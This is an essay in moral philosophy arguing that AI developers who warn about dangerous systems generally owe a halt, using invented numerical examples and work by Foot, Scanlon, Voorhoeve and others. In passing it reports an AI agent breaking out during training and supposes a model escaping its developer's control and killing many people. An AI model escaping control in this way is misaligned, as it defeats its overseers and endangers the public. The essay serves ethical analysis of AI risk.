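Suppose a developer has gone bankrupt and left an AI system running, and there is a 2% chance that the system will cause a disaster that kills a million people. A network company that had no part in building the system can either publish a warning or stop the system by shutting down part of its own network for several months. Nobody else is running or building anything similar, so rivals can't affect the result. The numbers are made up.

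A warning lets some users protect themselves and lowers the risk from 2% to 1.9%, which saves (0.020 − 0.019) × 1,000,000 = 1,000 lives in expectation. A shutdown lowers the risk to 0.5% and saves (0.020 − 0.005) × 1,000,000 = 15,000 in expectation. Saving 1,000 lives does a great deal of good, but the choice between warning and halting depends on the 14,000 additional lives a shutdown would save.

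To compare those lives with the company's losses, we count one death as equivalent to $10 million, the order of magnitude American regulators use when they weigh the cost of safety rules. An extra cost of $1 billion then gives C = 100. The table applies the formula to three possible costs.

| Extra cost of halting | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Must halt | Must halt | Must halt |
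| $10 billion | Must halt | Must halt | May only warn |
| $100 billion | Must halt | May only warn | May only warn |

When m is 10, the verdict changes at a price of $14 billion, because C is then 1,400 and 10 times 1,400 equals the 14,000 extra lives.

Harm to other people also counts, but without the multiplier, because the company has no special claim to favour itself over people who need its network. If the shutdown would cut off emergency calls and cause 3,000 deaths, the halt would save 11,000 more lives than the warning, and the verdict changes at $11 billion.

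Showing that a full shutdown is too expensive does not show that a warning is enough, because the company also has other options. Suppose a full shutdown would cost $20 billion more than a warning. With m at 10, the company may refuse it. But suppose the company could also shut the network down for just a week while engineers remove the system from the most vulnerable computers. This would reduce the risk to 1.2% and cost $500 million more than a warning. Compared with a warning, the pause would save another 7,000 lives at a weighted cost of only 500, so the company must pause.

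Some philosophers will object to adding up small risks across a million people, and Scanlon's own theory generally compares people's complaints one at a time. Suppose the company has a million equal shareholders. At the $14 billion threshold, each loses $14,000, while each person at risk has their chance of dying cut by 1.4 percentage points, which is worth $140,000 at the same rate. The ratio is again ten to one, so the two methods agree here. They can disagree if the loss falls on a few people. On the one-at-a-time view, a shutdown that bankrupts a handful of families is harder to demand than an equally expensive one that costs many shareholders a little each.

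### How uncertainty changes the verdict

The probabilities in the example are invented. In practice someone would have to estimate them, and the verdict can be very sensitive to mistakes. If the real risks are all ten times smaller, with m still at 10, the halt still removes about three quarters of the danger, but it saves only 1,400 more lives than the warning, and the company may refuse once the extra cost passes $1.4 billion. To reach a verdict, a rescuer therefore needs to know how large the danger is, as well as how much more effective halting is than warning.

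Doubt about whether a halt would work lowers its value without removing it. If there is an even chance that the shutdown does no more good than the warning, its expected advantage falls from 14,000 lives to 7,000, and the company no longer has to halt if doing so would cost more than $7 billion. It would still have to halt at a cost of $1 billion. Uncertainty about how well the warning would work matters just as much. If users respond so well that the warning alone brings the risk down to 0.6%, the shutdown saves only 1,000 more lives, and anything above $1 billion is too much to demand.

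Average estimates can also mislead. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities:

- The disaster would kill 1.9 million people. The risk is 1.0% after a warning and 0.8% after a halt, so halting saves 3,800 more lives.
- The disaster would kill 100,000 people. The risk is 2.8% after a warning and 0.2% after a halt, so halting saves 2,600 more lives.

As in the original example, the disaster kills a million people on average, and the risk is 1.9% after a warning and 0.5% after a halt. But the halt saves an average of 3,200 more lives than the warning, not the 14,000 those averages imply, because it works best against the smaller disaster. If a halt works best against the larger disaster, the averages understate the case for halting. An estimator therefore has to consider whether a halt would work in the situations that would kill the most people.

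Even on the original numbers, there is a 98.6% chance that the shutdown will save nobody the warning wouldn't have saved. In Horton's building, by contrast, the rescuer can see both children. This uncertainty makes halting psychologically harder, and much harder to defend afterwards to shareholders who have lost money and seen no disaster. But most precautions, including fire doors, are also likely to save nobody, and that doesn't show that taking them was a mistake.

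### When a warning is enough

A warning is enough when it prevents harm as well as a halt would. If the network company can tell users about a single software fix that nearly all of them will install within hours, pW may be as low as pS, and a shutdown would cause disruption without adding protection. A warning can also work better than a halt, for instance when copies of the dangerous system are running on networks that the company doesn't control.

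A warning is also enough when the rescuer lacks the time or power to do more, like a driver whose brakes have failed or a developer whose model's weights are already public. But a driver who neglected the brakes, or a developer who published the weights despite knowing the danger, is still responsible for that earlier choice.

Finally, halting may demand a greater sacrifice than anyone can ask of a rescuer. A rescuer who declines to halt for this reason must have considered partial halts that demand less, and still owes the best warning they can reasonably give. The lesson of the two children applies here almost unchanged, because a useful warning often takes about as much effort as a vague one. If the network company can tell hospitals which machines to disconnect but publishes only a general statement of concern, it has made much the same choice as the rescuer who loses both arms and saves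 only one child.

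## When the one who warns is also making the danger

The network company in the last example had no part in building the system it could shut down. Suppose instead that it built the system and runs it for profit. A shutdown would save as many lives and cost as much as before, but the company now has far less freedom to refuse, because it would only be ceasing to endanger strangers, not rescuing them from a danger somebody else had created.

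AI developers who warn about their own systems are also making the danger. For them, halting mostly means stopping their own work, so they have a duty not to harm people as well as a duty to help them.

### Doing harm and allowing it

The philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished four ways in which a person can be involved in a sequence of events that ends in harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, by Fiona Woollard, Frances Howard-Snyder and Charlotte Unruh, sets them out. A cart on a hill can illustrate them:

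- Initiating: Sue pushes the cart, which rolls down and injures Bill.
- Sustaining: the cart is slowing down, and Sue keeps it rolling.
- Enabling: a rock would stop the cart, and Sue takes the rock away.
- Forbearing to prevent: Sue could put a rock in the cart's path but does not.

Foot counted initiating or sustaining a harmful sequence of events as doing harm, and enabling or forbearing to prevent one as allowing it. She held that doing harm is harder to justify, because a person's right against interference is usually stronger than their right to be helped. Warren Quinn looked for a deeper reason. He argued that if others were allowed to injure someone whenever they stood to gain more than that person lost, the person's body would in effect belong to the community.

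Some philosophers deny that the distinction between doing harm and allowing it matters. James Rachels compared Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who comes to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith. Rachels argued in *Killing and Starving to Death* that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. This view would not help developers, because it makes the duty to help as strict as the duty not to harm.

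In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993), Jeff McMahan considered a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. He found it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than the loss of an entire extra life. A developer that expects its AI to save more people than it endangers might argue the same way. But it would then have to count everyone's losses impartially, and could hardly give extra weight to its own revenue.

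### A training run still under way

Leaving a run going fits Foot's description of sustaining, because the run continues only while the company supplies computers and power. It can still look like doing nothing, since the engineers started the run weeks ago.

Quinn reached a similar verdict in a case about a train. You are on board, hurrying to save some people from drowning, when you see a person tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it continue so that you can reach the drowning people. Quinn held that you kill the person on the track, although you never touch the controls, because the train's motion serves your purpose. If you had some other reason for not stopping the train, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, he would not call it killing.

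A developer that continues a dangerous run because it wants the finished model is like the passenger who wants the train to arrive. The comparison holds even if the developer hopes to do good with the model, since the passenger is also on a rescue mission. It still holds if the developer warns others about the danger.

Halting a run does not become aid just because it is expensive, though the expense can make it feel like a donation to public safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates whether someone does harm from how hard the harm is to avoid. In one of its examples, a driver whose brakes have failed has to cling to a tree to keep a light vehicle from running into a pedestrian. Hanging on may be exhausting, but the driver is still only avoiding killing someone.

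How much a halt achieves depends on where the danger lies. If the model might break out during training, as an OpenAI agent did in September, stopping the run ends the developer's contribution to that danger. If the danger is what the model could do after release, the developer could in principle finish the run and keep the model secure and unreleased.

That is good enough only if the company would resist the pressure to release it. Unruh's *Letting Climate Change* discusses a person prone to drunk driving, who ought to order a cab before going out, even if the ride costs more than saving a life through charity would. A company that doubts it will hold back later has a similar reason to stop early, or to give someone else the power to stop it.

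### A finished model the developer still controls

Withholding a model just means not taking the further step of releasing it. If OpenAI was right that GPT-6.1 Astra was unsafe to release, it owed it to the people at risk to cancel the model, even at the loss of a product. A warning might have let customers accept the danger to themselves, but they could not have accepted it for outsiders whose systems the model might enter.

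A developer might object that its safeguards are its own, so lifting them would only withdraw protection it had chosen to give. McMahan's account lends this some support. On his account, withdrawing protection counts as allowing harm only if you provided the protection yourself, and it either needs more from you to continue or has not yet begun to work. If your accountant is about to give a tenth of your income to a starving village by mistake and you phone to stop the payment, you allow deaths. But if a firefighter has placed a self-standing net under your falling enemy and you pull it away, you do harm. A developer's sandbox is its own and takes constant work to maintain, so by these criteria opening it might count as merely allowing whatever follows.

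The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that the same criteria awkwardly imply that a hangman who owns the trapdoor might merely allow an innocent man to die. Samuel Rickless classes most removals of barriers as allowing harm, but he treats the gallows as an exception because nothing threatened the man until the hangman pulled the lever. A confined model may already be dangerous, but only because the developer made it. Removing its safeguards exposes people to something the developer created, which is very different from cancelling a gift.

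### A model beyond recall

Withdrawing a model from use stops the developer's contribution to the danger, much as halting a run does. But it cannot repair a breach that has already happened, and it achieves very little once the weights are public. The developer can then no longer meet its duty by stopping, and must try to undo the danger or at least contain it.

Jason Hanna's *Doing, Allowing, and the Moral Relevance of the Past* (2015) is about the duty to keep one's own past actions from causing harm. In the version of the case that Unruh uses, a woman put poison in a teapot this morning, and the man who drinks from it every afternoon will die unless she warns him now. If she stays silent, what she did this morning will become a killing, though the silence itself would not be one. A warning is enough if she can only reach him by phone, but if she is standing beside the teapot, she should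 pour the tea away.

Two variations show how strong her duty is. In one, she has time either to warn the man or to save several strangers from drowning, and Hanna's intuition is that she must warn him. In the other, several people are about to drink the tea, but she may not drive over an unconscious stranger blocking a narrow mountain road, even though that is the only way to reach them. Her duty to undo what she has done therefore seems stronger than an ordinary duty to help, but weaker than the duty not to harm someone now.

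Ingmar Persson suspects moral self-indulgence here, and asks why anyone should care more about their own violations of rights than about everybody's. Unruh replies that the poisoner wronged the man by putting him in danger, and so owes him something she does not owe the strangers. Unruh thinks this holds even if the poisoner was blameless, for instance because somebody had mislabelled a jar of arsenic as sugar. She also thinks companies can owe such duties over time, so a new chief executive could not disown a model that the previous one published.

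Under the first variation, a developer whose dangerous weights are already public should help hospitals and software firms fix the flaws its model can exploit before it spends the same money on curing an unrelated disease. A detailed warning may be a large part of that help. Under the second variation, the developer must not cripple a hospital's computers, even to erase a copy of the model.

A plan to train a riskier model as a defence against the first one would be harder to judge. Hanna's reasoning counts against putting new people in serious danger to rescue those already in it. The objection is weaker if the same people bear both risks and the new model would leave each of them safer overall.

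### How much more the source must bear

In *Responding to Global Poverty*, Barry and Øverland compare the responsibilities of bystanders, who can merely help, and of people who have contributed to a harm. They call a responsibility stringent to the extent that people cannot escape it by citing the sacrifices it requires or other good they could do instead, and must make large sacrifices to put things right if they fail to meet it. In their view, bystanders must make moderate sacrifices to help people in severe need, people who enable harm must make larger ones, and people who do harm must make larger ones still.

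One reason given for demanding more of people who do or enable harm than of those who merely fail to prevent it is that their victims can normally say they would be fine if that person had not been around. *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (Barry, 2019) illustrates the difference with a swimming pool. If you negligently knock someone in, you must make very large sacrifices, if necessary, to save them from drowning. If you negligently failed to warn someone who is now at risk of drowning, you need not go as far. A developer that warns about its own system is still not a bystander, just as you would not be one if you shouted "look out" while knocking someone into the water.

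Neither work puts a figure on the difference. In the earlier comparison of a halt with a warning, the difference would lower the multiplier on the company's own losses. Any multiplier below 7 would oblige the network company to accept the $20 billion shutdown, which it could refuse as a bystander. In *On the enforceability of poverty-related responsibilities*, Burri and Christie agree with Barry and Øverland that duties to assist demand less than duties not to contribute to harm, but reject their view of how far others may enforce the two kinds of duty.

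Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, accepts much of this but thinks Barry and Øverland draw the boundaries too narrowly. They define doing harm by a complete causal process, which in simple cases means a transfer or release of physical energy. Woollard notes that an online payment or a new law can also be a link in an unbroken sequence. Her broader notion suits AI better because much of the harm would happen through software.

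### Whether imposing a risk counts as harming

Most people who risk others' safety end up harming nobody. If a dangerous training run finishes without incident, it is hard to name a victim, and the developer could argue that the strict duty not to harm never applied.

But an act that is unlikely to cause harm still counts as doing harm, rather than allowing it, if the harm occurs. Someone who adds small doses of poison to a victim's meals has killed him if he dies, even if he had a 20% chance of surviving. Unruh adds that a moral distinction would be of little use if people could apply it only after the harm had occurred. Developers have to decide about a run before they know how it will end.

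An AI run that never hurts anybody may still wrong people. John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that exposing people to risk can wrong them even if no harm follows, because it takes safe options away from them. If someone buries a mine in a field, the neighbours can no longer cross the field safely, even if nobody ever steps on the mine. A global AI risk may leave people with no safe option. But very small risks barely narrow anyone's choices, so Oberdiek's argument does not make every risk as serious as an injury.

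A duty not to do harm should not forbid every act that puts others at risk, because ordinary life would become impossible. Every driver endangers pedestrians. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that almost anything a person does may lead to unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so a strict duty against doing harm seems to require doing as little as possible. Unruh's reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions, depends on whether conduct raises anyone's risk as judged beforehand. A trip to the shops does not foreseeably raise the risk to anyone living centuries from now, but a training run that the developer itself thinks could go catastrophically wrong does raise people's risk.

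Driving also raises the risk to other people, yet it seems permissible. Sven Ove Hansson's explanation, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, with exceptions when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Pedestrians accept some danger from cars, but nearly everyone benefits from roads, and drivers have to follow rules they did not write for themselves.

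A developer could argue that AI passes Hansson's test because it will bring better medicine to everyone. This is a serious argument, but a pause only postpones those benefits, so the developer would have to compare going ahead now with going ahead after a pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run exposes a billion people to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, and that the finished model would save 1 in 50,000 of them every year. The run causes 10,000 deaths in expectation and saves 20,000 lives in the first year alone. A six-week pause would lose about 2,300 of those lives. If the safety work done in that time halved the risk, the pause would prevent 5,000 of the expected deaths, so refusing it would be wrong even though the run would be worth its risk.

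### Harm through other hands

Criminals who misuse a model would cause many of the harms that worry developers and would bear most of the blame, but the developer would still have contributed. Barry gives the example of a country that sells arms to a dictatorial regime, which uses them to terrorise its people. The seller enables the harm, and Barry regards knowingly supplying the means as a particularly problematic way of contributing to it. A seller with no reason to expect misuse would have a better excuse, but a developer that has publicly warned of bioterrorism can hardly call it unforeseeable.

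The developer's responsibility for harm from the system's own acts is less settled. Woollard argues that how the distinction between doing and allowing applies to a machine's designers depends partly on norms and conventions that do not exist yet. Still, if an AI system is not a responsible agent, nobody stands between the developer and the victim to take over the blame, and the system resembles Quinn's train. If it is a responsible agent, the developer at least enabled the harm by creating it and giving it the means to act. Being unable to predict what the system will do could lessen the developer's blame for a particular act, but the developer can still decide whether to run the system.

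It may be just as wrong for a company to cause harm even if other companies would cause the same harm anyway. Howard-Snyder describes an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a prisoner to death. Had Franz stayed at home, a colleague would have done the same at the same time. Franz still kills the prisoner, and in her view his colleague's readiness to do it does not lessen the wrong.

Barry considers a case in which ten people separately dump waste in a river and poison Sally, who lives downstream, although any five loads would have killed her. One of the ten, Susan, knows that enough of the others will dump theirs to kill Sally. Barry concedes that Susan may add her waste if that is the only way to save two other people, though not if Sally's death depended on her load. But Susan still contributes to the death, and without so strong a reason she should keep her waste out of the river.

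A developer can use Susan's excuse only if it knows that its own work makes no difference. That is hard to show if every run is a separate chance of disaster. Two independent runs with a 1% risk each have a combined risk of 1.99%, almost twice the risk of one.

### Who has to make the case

Anyone who asks a bystander for a large sacrifice has to show that the danger is serious and that the sacrifice would help. But when a company's own work is the danger, the company has to give the people it exposes a justification for continuing.

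This matters most when the evidence is poor. Barry's *Précis of Responding to Global Poverty* argues that people unsure whether they have contributed to poverty should err towards doing too much for those they may have harmed, rather than wait for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Unruh imagines a poisoner who is unsure whether she put arsenic or sugar in the tea. Unruh's intuition is that the poisoner may, and perhaps must, go back and pour it away, even if she is only 75% sure it is poisoned and doing so means leaving five strangers to die of arsenic they have certainly swallowed.

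Few people put the chance of an AI catastrophe from a single run anywhere near 75%, and Unruh concedes that such a strong concern with one's own conduct is hard to justify. A developer cannot be expected to answer every imaginable fear, but it should answer a warning sign in its own tests. The developer could show that the risk is very small, or that the people exposed stand to gain and no reasonable halt would make them safer. A bystander may reasonably wait for better evidence before making a large sacrifice, but a developer that waits while the run continues is imposing the risk.

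## What a warning achieves when development continues

Suppose a developer continues a dangerous training run but warns the public honestly and in detail. The people at risk now know more, and the developer may feel that part of the responsibility has passed to them. T. M. Scanlon's work on choice helps show when a warning shifts responsibility in this way. In his main example, officials have a very good reason to do something dangerous.

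### The town that moves its waste

In *The Significance of Choice*, Scanlon (1986) imagined town officials who must dig up hazardous waste from an illegal dump near people's homes. If they leave it there, it will eventually seep into the water supply. Moving it will release chemicals that can damage the lungs of unusually sensitive people, though anyone who stays indoors will be safe. The officials pick a remote new site, fence off both places, wet the waste down and carry it in covered trucks when few people are about. They also tell everyone to stay indoors, using signs, mailings, broadcasts and sound trucks.

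Two people still come to harm. A man never hears the warning and goes for his usual walk. A woman hears it, becomes curious, sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence.

Scanlon stipulates that the officials did everything anyone could reasonably expect of them, so neither victim has a valid complaint. But the reasons seem to differ. In the man's case, the officials had reached the limit of what they had to spend on protecting people. The woman seems to have given up her complaint by choice. Scanlon calls this the Forfeiture View, which holds that someone who knowingly passes up a chance to avoid a harm cannot complain of it afterwards.

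He rejects that view. On his account, the position the officials put the woman in before she chose anything leaves her with no complaint. She knew about the danger and could easily avoid it, and the fence and the guards also protected her. People have good reason to want a chance like that, since most will use it to stay safe. The warning is then one more protective measure, like the covers on the trucks.

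Scanlon supports this with the example of a resident who hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by. This man never decided to take a risk, yet he seems to have no stronger complaint than the woman. Scanlon also points out that people know they sometimes choose badly, so they can reasonably want some protection from their own mistakes. A voluntary choice does not by itself show that the officials did enough.

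### Warnings that predictably fail

The warning did the curious woman no good, because it only made her want to look. Scanlon conceded this in *What We Owe to Each Other*, but answered that people in general have reason to value such a warning. Alex Voorhoeve, in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* (2007), objects that officials can often predict how a population will respond to a particular warning. Governments use such predictions when they replace written health warnings on cigarette packets with more effective pictures. If officials know that a standard warning will leave somebody like the curious woman in danger, they can't count the warning as a benefit to that person, even if they don't know who it is.

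Voorhoeve compares three policies, and supposes that the officials can predict the results. He calls the woman Curious and the man Walker.

| Policy | Walker | Curious |
|---|---|---|
| Inform Everyone: a standard warning reaches the whole town | Stays indoors, unharmed | Goes to look, severe lung disease |
| Vivid Warning: a more persuasive warning reaches almost everyone | Never hears it, severe lung disease | Stays indoors, unharmed |
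| Low Emissions: a cover makes the dust much less harmful, but the warning misses some people | Never hears it, coughs for a week | Stays indoors, unharmed |

One person becomes severely ill under each of the first two policies, but most people would prefer Inform Everyone, because Curious at least had a chance to avoid the harm. The Forfeiture View supports this preference. But it also has the implication, which is very hard to accept, that Inform Everyone is better than Low Emissions, since Walker could complain about his cough and Curious could not complain about her ruined lungs.

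Voorhoeve therefore rejects the Forfeiture View too, though he thinks Scanlon's own arguments against it fail. The case of the forgetful resident, for example, shows only that people can lose a complaint without making a conscious choice. In Voorhoeve's alternative, we judge an informed and capable person's situation by the outcomes open to them and by how strongly they are disposed to choose the good ones. If we could not reasonably expect someone to avoid the harm, we look only at what happens to them. On this view, Inform Everyone is better than Vivid Warning, but making the dust less harmful, as Low Emissions does, is better still.

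### Who can stay indoors

A user who learns that a chatbot invents facts can check its answers, avoid asking it medical questions, or stop using it. If the user then copies an invented fact into a report without checking it, they bear much of the responsibility for the mistake.

Even so, the developer has to consider how people actually behave. Scanlon thinks that a long-term contract should not bind a fourteen-year-old who signed it without adult guidance, because too many fourteen-year-olds choose unwisely, even though some choose well. A notice under a chatbot's answers is similarly weak protection if the developer knows that many users are children or that most adults ignore the notice. Voorhoeve's argument suggests that if the developer can reasonably make the answers more accurate, it should do that instead of relying on a notice.

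Now suppose the developer announces that its next model could escape the company's control and kill a great many people. Nobody can avoid this risk by staying indoors or moving to another country, and people who have never used AI face the same risk as frequent users. On Voorhoeve's view, these people are in Walker's position even though they have heard the warning, because it gives them no way to avoid the harm.

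People who have been warned can still vote, protest or write to their representatives, and if enough of them act together they might bring about a halt. That possibility is a strong reason to give the warning. But no individual controls the result, and a person who campaigns for a halt and loses is in as much danger as a person who never cared. In Scanlon's moral theory, a principle must be one that no affected person could reasonably reject. A majority that ignores a warning therefore can't waive the complaints of the people who took it seriously.

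Many warnings fall between these two cases. A hospital with two days' notice of a software flaw and no security team is much closer to Walker's position than one whose staff can install a fix.

The town case also has features that a developer's case may lack. The officials had an overwhelming reason to move the waste, and besides giving the warning, they used the fences, covers and quiet hours. Scanlon argues that people can reasonably reject a principle that makes them live with choices they made under terrible conditions, if others could have improved those conditions without great sacrifice. A developer could improve the conditions under which hospitals have to respond by pausing until they have fixed their software.

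### Warning, consent and assumption of risk

A developer can warn people without any response from them. Consent requires the people at risk to give someone permission to expose them to a danger. A person can also assume a risk without giving anyone permission, by knowingly facing a danger they could have avoided.

Another of Scanlon's residents has an outdoor project that she values highly, and the day of the excavation is perfect for it. After considering her age and health, she decides the project is worth the risk and goes outside. She has assumed the risk of breathing in the chemicals, but she has not given the officials permission to leave the trucks uncovered.

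Consent can also fail when someone appears to give it. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon notes that coercion, missing information or a false belief can prevent a choice from making its result legitimate. Scanlon thinks the force of a waiver signed by a rock climber depends on the conditions of the choice as well as on what the climber knew and intended. One such condition is that a climber who dislikes the terms can choose not to climb.

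A warning tells people about a risk but does not give them a way to refuse it. People who hear that a new model might cause a catastrophe have not agreed to the risk by failing to object. Nor have they assumed it by carrying on with their lives, since they had no safer alternative. Infants and people not yet born cannot agree to the risk at all.

Calling people who have heard a warning "responsible" for what happens next can easily blur these points. Scanlon (2019), in *Health Care and Responsibility*, separates several meanings of the word, including one that limits what others owe a person and another that justifies blaming the person. A user who trusts a chatbot with a tax return despite a clear notice may have less of a claim against the developer without deserving any blame. Somebody who ignores the politics of AI might deserve mild blame, but the developer would still owe them just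 as much protection.

### If one does not halt, one ought to warn

A developer that refuses to halt still has an obligation to warn, even if the warning cannot shift responsibility to anyone else. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning one that applies because another duty has been violated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the everyday examples of apologising to a friend you have hurt and paying a fine for overdue library books. The warning does not fulfil the duty to halt, just as paying the fine does not mean the books were returned on time.

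These obligations are surprisingly hard to express in logic. Roderick Chisholm showed why in 1963 with four sentences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* analyses:

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- He does not go.

All four sentences could obviously be true together, but they contradict each other in standard deontic logic, the best-known formal system for reasoning about obligations. In that system, the first two imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, the last two imply that he ought not to, and these obligations cannot both hold.

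One way to try to avoid the contradiction is to place the whole conditional inside the "ought", but the resulting formula cannot show why warning is better than silence. For a developer, the formula would be "it ought to be that, if the developer does not halt, it warns". In standard deontic logic, this follows from "the developer ought to halt", but so does "it ought to be that, if the developer does not halt, it stays silent".

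Many logicians therefore use a separate symbol for conditional obligation. Let h mean that the developer halts and w that it warns. O means "it ought to be that", ¬ means "not", and the vertical bar means "given that". The developer's situation is then:

- O(h): the developer ought to halt.
- O(w | ¬h): given that it does not halt, it ought to warn.
- ¬h: it does not halt.
- w: it warns.

We can interpret these symbols by ranking the developer's options from best to worst. Suppose the order is halting, continuing with a warning, and continuing in silence. O(h) is true because halting is the best option. O(w | ¬h) is true because continuing with a warning is the best option left if the developer does not halt. The second statement compares only ways of continuing, so it cannot make continuing acceptable.

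| What the developer does | Duty to halt | Duty to warn if it does not halt |
|---|---|---|
| Halts | Met | Does not arise |
| Continues and warns | Breached | Met |
| Continues in silence | Breached | Breached |

The four statements about the developer are also consistent, because a developer can halt and warn, so it can have both duties at once. The usual translation of Chisholm's statements is inconsistent because it implies that Jones should both tell his neighbours and not tell them.

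A developer often has more than two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates Michael McKinsey's theory of levels of obligation with Ben, who has three buttons. The first kills one person, the second two and the third three. He can easily press none, but he presses the third. On McKinsey's theory, Ben has failed in three obligations, because he ought to have pressed nothing, or failing that the first button, or failing that the second. Similarly, if a developer ought to halt, or failing that to pause for a month, or failing that to warn, it fails in two obligations by only warning.

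### Gentle murder and responsible development

James Forrester made the puzzle harder in 1984 with the sentence "If Doe kills his mother, then it is obligatory that he kills her gently". Suppose Doe is going to kill her. It seems to follow that he ought to kill her gently. But killing gently entails killing, and in standard deontic logic anyone obliged to do something is also obliged to do whatever it entails, so Doe would be obliged to kill his mother.

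Some logicians block this conclusion by restricting when a conditional duty becomes an unconditional one. Doe's plan to kill his mother isn't enough to show that he ought to kill her gently. That would follow only if nobody could still prevent the killing. Until then he ought not to kill her, although a gentle killing would be less bad than a cruel one.

A developer can warn without continuing development, so an obligation to warn doesn't imply an obligation to continue. Killing gently, by contrast, requires killing, and "continuing responsibly, with full warnings" likewise requires continuing. A developer that ought to halt makes Doe's mistake if it reasons that because it ought to develop its dangerous model responsibly, it ought to develop it.

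Calling a warning "the least we can do" can hide the same mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the phrase seems to pick out the minimum among acceptable options. If a developer ought to halt, warning and continuing is better than continuing in silence, but it is still not acceptable.

Another possible escape is to call halting an "ideal" obligation and warning the "actual" one. José Carmo and Andrew Jones built a logical system that distinguishes obligations in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here. If you promise to help a friend on Friday, you have an ordinary obligation to help for as long as you can, and you become obliged to apologise once it is settled that you won't. A developer can stop a training run for as long as it is under way, so its duty to halt still applies.

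Warnings are still worth giving. The chemical company Hooker knew about the hazard from its buried waste at Love Canal, in New York State, but did not tell homeowners there. According to the Online Ethics Center, the company admitted two decades later that it had kept quiet because a warning might look like an acceptance of liability. Its silence did not make it any less at fault. By 1978, residents were finding toxic chemicals resurfacing around their homes. Whatever else Hooker ought to have done about the waste, a warning would have given those families a chance to protect themselves.

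### A developer that expects not to stop

A developer might accept that it ought to halt if it could trust itself to do so, but predict that it won't halt. Philosophers disagree about whether such predictions change what a person ought to do. Their standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith devised in 1978. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a well-known version in 1986.

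In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never writes the review, the student will get no offer at all. She is able to write the review, but if she agreed to, she would not.

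Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think she ought to decline, because what would happen if she declined is better than what would happen if she agreed. Possibilists think she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she could do.

A developer deciding whether to promise a halt could face a choice with the same structure. The best outcome is that it promises to halt and does so. The next best is that it promises nothing and openly warns that it is continuing. The worst is that it promises to halt and quietly resumes, because governments and hospitals would relax their own precautions. If the developer would in fact resume, the actualist says that it ought not to promise and should give the warning instead, while the possibilist says that it ought to promise and then keep the promise.

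Both answers face objections. Possibilism tells the developer to make a promise it would break, which would lead to the worst result. Possibilists can reply that the developer also has a conditional obligation not to promise, given that it would not keep its word, which brings back the contrary-to-duty structure. Actualism lets people escape obligations by having bad characters. It also implies that a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today ought to kill someone today, even though he could easily kill nobody on either day.

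On either view, a developer's prediction that it won't halt doesn't excuse it from halting now. An actualist asks what would happen if the developer halted. If people would be much safer, the developer ought to halt, even if it is unwilling. Smith later refined her own actualist view to make explicit that we should not treat what someone is freely doing now as fixed when deciding what they ought to do now.

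Jackson and Pargetter hold that Procrastinate ought to decline, but also that she ought to agree and write the review, considered as a single course of action. If she did the best she can, she would breach no obligation. To hold both views, they have to deny that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them, which many philosophers find hard to accept. But on their view, a developer that warns because it would break a promise to halt has still failed to do something it ought to have done.

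Timmerman describes a "practical" ought that takes people's failings into account, under which they should sometimes do something that is still wrong because they would otherwise do something even worse later. Outsiders can also give useful advice without stating the whole obligation. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, imagines a contrary child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right. Similarly, a regulator that expects a developer to refuse a halt may ask only for a warning, without conceding that a warning is all the developer owes.

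Like the person prone to drunk driving, a developer that doubts its future conduct has a reason to stop early, and even a small doubt can be enough. Suppose a company plans to start a risky training run and stop at the first sign of danger. In invented units, the run is worth 100 to the world if the company would stop when it should and −1,000 if it would not, while not starting is worth 0. If p is the chance that the company would fail to stop, starting is worthwhile on average only when 100 × (1 − p) is greater than 1,000 × p, which means p must be below about 9%. An actualist who thinks the chance is higher will say the company should not start.

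A possibilist might let the company start, since it could stop later. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson illustrate another weakness of possibilism with Apathetic Andy, who could play video games tonight and give to charity tomorrow, but will give only if he spends tonight reading Peter Singer. Possibilism permits the video games, because he could play them and still give. Similarly, if a company will stop only after giving an outside body the power to stop it, letting it skip that step seems wrong.

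Douglas Portmore's intermediate view, securitism, handles this better. Its test is which future conduct a person can secure by what they intend now. If a company can set up a binding arrangement today that ensures it will stop, it cannot treat its later weakness as a fact beyond its control.

### What a developer has to deny

Suppose a developer ought to halt a dangerous AI system, and ought to warn people if it does not. If it continues, it owes people a warning, but giving one does not end its breach of the duty to halt. The breach would remain even if the developer denied that it had a duty to warn or predicted that it would continue. A developer that continues can avoid this conclusion only by denying that it ought to halt.

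The developer could argue that the danger is too small to require a halt, or that halting would do too little good to justify its drawbacks. Even after warning people, it would still need such an argument to succeed, unless the warning protected them about as well as a halt would. A warning cannot do that for a public that has no way to avoid a catastrophe.

Amodei rejects the premise because he believes AI can be built safely. Anthropic's public warnings may be sincere and useful, but they are not evidence that he is right.

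## Why product law and safety engineering put warnings last

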